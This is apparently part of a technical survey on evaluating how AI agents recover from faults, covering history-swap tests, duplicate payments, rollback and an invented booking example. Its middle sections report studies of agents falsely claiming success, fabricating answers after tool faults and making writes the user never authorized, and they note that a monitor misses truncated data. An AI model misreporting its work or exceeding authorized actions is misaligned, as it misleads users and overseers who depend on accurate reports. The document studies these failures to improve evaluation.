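In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), a weak model, GPT-4o mini, first attempted tasks in a computer terminal. Letta kept the runs that failed and let five stronger models take over. These models averaged 26.3% on the terminal tasks from a fresh start and 11.2% when they took over failed runs. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the tasks GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than the full set.

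Letta then varied what the new agent inherited. Some agents got only the altered files and system, some also got a summary of the earlier actions, and some got the full list of actions. Agents performed best with only the files and system and worst with the full list. Letta's announcement gives no scores for these three conditions, so the size of the difference is unclear. The result supports the idea that a bad record can mislead an agent, but it doesn't test whether agents copy themselves, because the mistakes in the record were another model's.

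*ContinuityBench*, a 2026 framework, interrupts agents partway through customer-service, app and terminal tasks. The agent resumes in the same environment with no history, a structured summary, or both the summary and a full list of its earlier actions. Average success for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash was 41.7% without an interruption and 28.0% with one. The summary alone did better than the summary with the full list in 11 of 18 settings.

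An 11 to 7 split is too close to even to show that the full list does harm. If the two were equally good and there were no ties, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 48% of the time. The safer conclusion is that more history didn't reliably help. An interrupted run also differs from a failed one, since much of the earlier work may be sound.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 1,039 tasks where one agent takes over from another. A structured record of the earlier work helped all six find the relevant evidence in a code repository, and helped most of them continue the task. Whether history helps or harms an agent probably depends on its mix of knowledge and error.

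### One fault or several?

The robot fault and the language-model fault have the same cause. Both systems learn to predict what comes next in recorded sequences, and in most sequences the recent past is a good guide to what follows. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, and the next answer on a page of arithmetic is more likely to be wrong if the page already has five mistakes than if it has none. Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning both kinds of pattern.

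It is more useful to treat the robot's habit and self-conditioning as separate faults because they depend on different things. The robot learns its habit during training, from correlations in its demonstrations. It will repeat a correct action past the point where it should stop, even if its history contains no mistake. Self-conditioning depends on the current conversation, so cleaning the history removes it without retraining. The model in the running-total task also became more likely to get its next answer wrong, rather than repeating its last one.

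Conversational inertia most closely resembles the robot problem, since the agent reproduces the form of its own earlier actions. The dozens of taps on a button that had moved, in the phone tests described earlier, look like the same problem, but they could also come from a failure to read the new screenshot. Other repeated actions come from lost records, as in *DeLoop*, or are sensible retries. A log full of identical actions is therefore a reason to investigate the cause, because deleting history might help an agent that imitates itself but would make a forgetful agent worse.

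### Swapping the history while the world stays the same

An evaluator can distinguish these causes with a history-swap test. It uses the same snapshots as the matched runs described earlier, but keeps the environment identical in every run and varies only the agent's history.

1. Choose a moment after the agent has made a mistake but can still recover. Save the files, the database and the message history.
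2. In the *full* run, restore everything and let the agent continue.
3. In the *errors-removed* run, cut the mistaken actions and the reasoning behind them. Keep any facts they revealed, and add a plain note of what they changed in the environment.
4. In the *summary* run, replace the history with a neutral account of what is done, what failed and what remains.
5. In the *no-history* run, give the agent only the original task and the environment as it now stands.

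The note in the third step preserves what the agent learned from the deleted actions. Suppose an agent has tried four times to edit a file that it has no permission to change. Deleting those attempts removes the bad example, but also the information that the file is locked, so the agent will probably try again. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the mistakes in the history were harmless. A note that the file is locked prevents this error by giving the agent that information without the bad example.

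Comparing only the full history with none can hide both effects. Suppose the agent recovers at these invented rates:

| History | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Full | 40% |
| Errors removed, facts kept | 60% |
| Neutral summary | 58% |
| None | 45% |

The difference between full and none splits into two parts:

Full − None = (Full − Errors removed) + (Errors removed − None)

Here, the mistakes in the record took 20 points from the agent and the useful knowledge in it added 15, for a net change of −5 (−20 + 15). An evaluator who ran only the full and no-history versions would see a five-point difference and might decide that history hardly matters.

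The summary run shows whether the agent can manage without a word-for-word record, as many agents must once their history grows too long. Someone should check the summaries before use, because a summary can repeat the agent's mistaken conclusion more confidently. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how errors in stored summaries and rules can spread to later tasks. The results vary by model. On a set of simulated science tasks, adding stored rules to the raw records lowered one model's success rate from 20.0% to 7.2% but raised another's from 51.7% to 56.3%.

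Cutting the errors also shortens the history, and a shorter history can help by itself. Another run can control for this by keeping the errors and cutting an equal length of routine steps that contain nothing the agent still needs. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing answers instead of deleting them. That is harder in a live environment, because an invented history of correct actions would not match the files the errors damaged.

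A history swap still can't distinguish automatic repetition from a reasonable retry. To tell them apart, the evaluator can keep the history and change only the latest reply, much as Zhou and colleagues kept the past second of driving and changed the destination. Trying a call once more makes sense after a timeout, but repeating it unchanged after "permission denied" is almost certainly pointless. An agent that repeats the call equally often after both replies is probably not responding to them.

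Much of this can be done with little compute by sampling only the next action, as Chen and colleagues did. Finding out whether a better next step leads to recovery requires full runs, and these can number in the thousands. *Handoff Debt* (2026) froze coding tasks at 181 points and had three models take over from each point with four versions of the history, which required 2,172 runs.

The results then suggest what to fix. If removing the errors helps, the developer can clean or summarize the history after a failure. If the agent does worst with no history, it needs a better record of what it has tried. If recovery is equally rare in all four runs, even though a competent agent could still finish from that snapshot, the history is probably not the main problem.

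## Scoring recovery, with a worked example

Matched runs and history swaps both compare success rates, so their results depend on how the evaluator defines success. The robot benchmarks described so far mostly check where the objects end up, which is usually enough for a block on a table. Software agents need a stricter score because an agent can book the right clinic after charging the patient twice, or leave a wrong booking in the database and tell the patient that everything is fine.

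### A correct result after a second payment

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what agents do when they send a payment, an email or some other write and the reply never arrives. The agents worked with six simulated services, and a program graded each run from a ledger of every effect. A run counts as an ordinary success if the right effects are in place at the end and the agent damaged no unrelated record. It counts as an exactly-once success only if no effect happened too many times. A run in which the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge can be an ordinary success, but not an exactly-once success.

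Frontier models told to do everything exactly once did well when a quick lookup could show what had happened. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, they checked before retrying, and only 0.5% of runs ended with a duplicate. When the payment was still on its way, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

More careful checking would not have solved this. Suppose an agent sends a payment, gets a timeout, opens the list of charges and finds nothing. The payment may be lost, or it may arrive in two minutes, and every lookup until then gives the same result. To guarantee that the task is completed even if the payment is lost, the agent must eventually send it again. If the original arrives after that, the customer pays twice. Li uses this argument to prove that checking alone can't guarantee a single payment unless the agent knows how long a request can stay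 in transit.

The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries, so that the service carries it out only once. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. A duplicate count therefore partly measures the tools, and an evaluator should record whether a key was available and whether a lookup could have shown if the original request had gone through.

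Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also warns that the final state can look correct despite redundant writes.

Agents also make unwanted writes when there is no fault. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and compared every write with a list of the writes the user had authorized. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorized write. Ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question first, inflate this figure. Those tasks have no goal to meet, so every run passes, and any write counts as a violation. On the 156 clear tasks, the figure was 4.1% (95% interval 2.2 to 6.4).

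The models also differed far more in unauthorized writes than in completed tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorized writes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorized writes in 7.5%. Since these writes happen even without a fault, a recovery test should subtract the number in the undisturbed run before attributing any to the fault.

### Avoiding a duplicate without knowing what happened

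After a crash, a system has to avoid repeating an action and find out whether the action took place. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the two separately. The study tests the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, not the model's decisions. Two models had already produced 96 responses to 24 constructed cases. Xu replayed these responses through several versions of the software while injecting ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after the target system had changed. The tool calls added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or moved a case from one stage to the next. A separate record at the target system showed what had happened.

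The full version records each action in a ledger with a fixed identity that the target recognizes. After a crash, it queries the target to check whether the action took effect, a step called *reconciliation*. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the counts below were identical on both.

| Outcome | Full version | Compared with | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects | 0/200 | Each of three simpler versions | 117/200 |
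| Effects with no final entry in the ledger | 0/170 | Version without the ledger functions | 170/170 |
| Successful recoveries | 300/300 | Version without the ledger functions | 200/300 |
| Outcome still unknown after a crash | 0/100 | Version without reconciliation | 100/100 |

The result in the second row is almost true by definition, because software that never writes final entries can't have any. The last row is more informative. Without reconciliation, the software repeated no actions, so an evaluator who counted only duplicates would give it a perfect score. But it couldn't tell whether any of the 100 actions had taken effect.

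In a follow-up experiment, Xu made the target's reply disappear or arrive late. The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but no case transitions, because the target accepted a transition only from the expected earlier stage. A repeated ticket update can leave the ticket as it was after the first update, so an evaluator can detect the repeat only from a log of operations. The repeat may also be harmless, unlike a second payment, so the evaluator should record the number of duplicates separately from the damage they cause.

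The full version also has drawbacks. It ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, and it does not mark an action as complete until it has stored evidence of the result. When Xu made that storage step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In another comparison, the full version never marked 25 actions as complete, even though the target showed exactly one effect for each. Such cases don't fit well under "success" or "failure", so evaluators should add "outcome unknown".

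This single-author preprint tests the author's own software, and its thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases. It shows convincingly that the outcomes can diverge, but provides little evidence of how often they do so in commercial systems.

### When the report is false

An agent that can't finish a task can still say so, which allows a person to step in. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* therefore sorts final answers into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications, which assert something wrong or unsupported. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, while an injector introduced nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabrications.

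A recovery rate alone would hide how often agents fabricate. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% and Claude Haiku in 19.0%. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 45.5%), but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, replacing honest failures.

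The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of answers were fabrications. When the system denied permission, only 15.3% were, and 78.1% were honest failures. To test whether the content of the reply caused this difference, the researchers injected a fault at the same point and changed only the reply. Fabrications made up 35.2% of answers after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty reply, and 16.0% after a plain refusal.

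"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. In one example, an agent reports total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure is $48,750, because a truncated reply contained only half the rows. The agent added up what it received and invented nothing. The report should still count in the score, because it is false and misleads anyone who relies on it just as an invented figure would. But the evaluator can't call the agent careless without knowing whether the agent had evidence that rows were missing.

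The study can't show whether looking again would have helped. The agent repeated the affected call more than once in only 55 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data. These faults were also permanent, so the same call would have returned damaged data again. The agent would have needed another source.

The researchers then added a monitor, which is a stronger model that checks for mistakes, and code that tests whether the numbers in an answer match the tools' replies. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabrications fell to 10.8%. On partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor is triggered by an error message, which a truncated reply doesn't contain. The code doesn't catch the problem either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. An evaluator must therefore compare the report with the authoritative state, not just with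 the agent's log.

Asking judges a narrow question also helps. Two language-model judges agreed on 67% of runs when they classified the agents' behaviour into categories such as "retry loop" or "drift", and on 94% when they only compared the final answer with the known truth and chose among the three outcomes.

False reports make up a large share of failures elsewhere. Advani found that 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, were false claims of success among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned behaviour researchers found. Anthropic and OpenAI now check their own models for false reports.

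An agent can also reach its goal and fail to report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, a 2026 study of agents that move around simulated rooms, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly moving around instead. A software agent that doesn't detect that it has finished could do more harm by making the same booking again.

### What rollback can and can't undo

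So far, recovery has meant continuing from a damaged state. Some systems now let an agent return to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's message history and working files at every step. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the history and files from that point and adds the note.

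To compare this with ordinary repair, the team took 50 failed runs of GPT-5.4 and continued each one twice from identical copies. Agents recovered in 8% of cases when they could only carry on from the damaged state and in 30% when they could rewind. In both conditions, the evaluator told the agent after each attempt which requirement it had failed, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent notices its own mistakes.

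Rewinding an agent has to restore both its history and its files. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% of runs without rewinding and 87.8% with it. When the software restored the history but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rewinding. The restored history described the files as they were before the agent changed them, which gave the agent the same kind of false belief that a silent change creates.

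AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs running elsewhere. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by combining snapshots of local files and programs with *compensating actions* for a remote database. Before the agent changes a row, the software saves the old values. On rollback, it restores them, starting with the latest change. The agent keeps its full history and receives a note that the environment was rolled back. On 50 database tasks, the system added about 3% to the running time.

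The prototype handles only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else changes the same data. It rejects any request that it can't reverse. That is safe, but it would prevent an agent from finishing a task that requires sending an email, because an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Even a reversible action can have lasting effects. An agent can cancel a wrong booking, but by then another patient may have found the slot full and gone elsewhere.

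An evaluator must therefore keep the ledger of effects outside the part of the system that gets rolled back, or a rollback will erase the evidence of a mistake along with the mistake. The score should cover abandoned attempts as well as the final one, so that a payment made before a rollback still counts. Results with and without rollback should also go in separate columns, because those with rollback measure the whole system and those without it measure the agent alone.

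Rollback can even undo the change that the evaluator introduced as the test. If the evaluator changes an address in a workspace file halfway through a run and the agent rewinds to an earlier point, AgentRewind restores the old file, and the agent may pass without responding to the change. In an office, the same rewind would delete a colleague's correction. The evaluator should store the address somewhere that rollback doesn't restore, or make the change again after every rollback.

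### Four things to record

| Measure | How to check it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Compare the database with the required result | The booking is for the old location |
| Side effects | Compare every write in the run with those the task permits, including writes that the agent later reversed | The agent paid twice and refunded one payment |
| Truth of the report | Compare the agent's final message with the database | The agent confirms a booking that doesn't exist |
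| Extra steps | Count the actions and time beyond those in the undisturbed run, including abandoned attempts | The agent takes 60 actions to fix a mistake that should take three |

The evaluator should count the runs that pass all of the first three measures, then report each type of failure separately. Averaging the measures would let a truthful message make up for a second payment. A run that stops and honestly explains why still fails the task, but it should have its own category. For extra steps, the evaluator should compare only tasks that the agent completed both with and without the change. Otherwise, an agent that gives up early will look efficient.

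### An invented test of 200 bookings

The test and results below are invented. An agent has to book 200 appointments. Its instructions are to use the location that is current when it books, and it can reopen the page showing the location at any time, which uses one action. A run succeeds only if the booking is right, the agent made no wrong or duplicate writes along the way, and its final message is true.

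| Run | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base: the location never changes | 160 | 80% |
| Pre: it changes before the agent first reads it | 150 | 75% |
| Mid: it changes after the agent has read it | 90 | 45% |

In the changed world, successes fall from 160 to 150, a drop of 5 percentage points. When the change happens partway through, they fall further, from 150 to 90, a drop of another 30 points. The total drop is 35 points, so timing accounts for six-sevenths of the loss.

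Because the runs are matched, the evaluator can also see what happened to each task:

| | Mid succeeded | Mid failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Base succeeded** | 84 | 76 |
| **Base failed** | 6 | 34 |

The agent lost 76 of its 160 original successes, or 47.5%. Unlike the 35-point drop, this figure measures the share of bookings that used to work and would now fail, so a hospital that already uses the agent may care more about it.

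To judge whether chance could explain the drop, the evaluator looks at the 82 tasks whose result changed. The other 118 came out the same way twice, so they don't show whether the change helped or hurt. If the change made no difference, each of the 82 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, as in the clinic comparison. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 76 to 6 would then be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*, which statisticians use for paired yes-or-no results.

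The size of the drop also needs a margin of error. With b tasks lost, c gained and n in total, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(82 − 70²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.038

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 7.4 points, so the approximate 95% interval is −35 ± 7.4, or from −42.4 to −27.6. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give a wider margin of 8.8 points.

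The evaluator should publish the lost and gained counts for every comparison, because the margin of error in the same formula depends on both. The five-point drop from Base to Pre could come from 10 tasks lost and none gained, which gives −5 ± 3.0, or from 20 lost and 10 gained, which gives −5 ± 5.3. In the second case, there may be no effect.

All of this assumes 200 separate tasks. If the evaluator made them from ten templates, or ran 20 tasks ten times each, the results would be much less certain than the formula suggests. In one of Xu's comparisons, treating every trial as independent gave a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. When Xu grouped the trials into 12 cases, eight favoured the full version and four were tied. A simple test on those cases gave a p-value of 0.008, or about 0.10 after correcting for 13 comparisons. Zhuang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by averaging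 the repeated runs of each task before comparing them.

### Why did the 110 bookings fail?

The agent failed in 110 of the 200 Mid runs. The logs show when it received the new location and when it first used the old one.

| Evidence of the change | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Before the agent used the old location | 20 |
| After it used the old location | 25 |
| Never | 65 |

In 90 of the 110 failures, the agent acted without any sign that the location had changed. At most 20 can be cases where it saw the new location in time but didn't use it. The scoring rule also matters for the 25 late cases. Suppose that in 15 of them the agent noticed its mistake, cancelled the wrong booking and made the right one. A score based only on the final state would then count 105 successes in Mid instead of 90.

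These counts don't show why the agent didn't look. It may simply not recheck records it has already read, or it may be following the pattern of its earlier actions, reading each page once and moving on. Two further runs help separate these explanations. Both start from the Mid snapshot, just after the location has changed.

In one, a neutral summary replaces the agent's history, as in the history-swap test. The summary has to include the old location and when the agent read it. Without the location, the agent would have to open the page, and the run would test the effect of looking instead of the effect of copying. With the summary, the agent succeeds in 96 tasks.

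In the other, the history stays the same, but the software reopens the location page before every write and shows it to the agent. The agent now succeeds in 150 tasks.

The agent's failure to look explains most of the loss much better than copying does. The forced re-read adds 60 successes, which brings the agent back to its Pre score and fits within the 90 failures in which it had no evidence in time. The summary adds only 6. An agent that mainly copied its earlier actions would do much better with the summary, which removes the pattern, and would gain little from the re-read, because it would carry on with its old plan even with the new location in front of it.

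Copying could still cause a small part of it. If 16 tasks succeeded only with the summary and 10 only without it, the summary's effect would be 3 ± 5.0 points, so a gain of up to 8 points would remain plausible. Copying may also have caused some of the 20 failures with early evidence, or the agent may have misread the page. The evaluator could check by repeating the history swap on those tasks alone, starting just after the agent saw the new location.

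The forced re-read may help for reasons other than new information, since it also makes the agent pause and puts the location at the end of its context. Reopening an unrelated page before each write would test the effect of the pause. The evaluator should also force re-reads in the Base runs, where nothing has changed, because Xiao and colleagues found that an extra look can turn a success into a failure. A re-read won't prevent every error, since it can't reveal a payment still in transit and the location could change again before the booking.

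These runs also don't show whether recovery training would help, because they all used the same trained model. The forced re-read suggests that the agent can usually book correctly once it has the new location, so teaching it to check bookings would probably help more than teaching it to repair them. Training on examples of useful checks might make the agent look again, or it might only teach the agent to recheck clinic pages.

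Answering that question would require the same kind of comparison suggested for the coding agents, in which differently trained copies continue from the same snapshots. Here, one copy would train on such examples and the other on ordinary bookings. If the first copy increases its checking only on clinic pages, or wastes actions rechecking records that never change, a software rule that forces a re-read before each booking may be the better solution.
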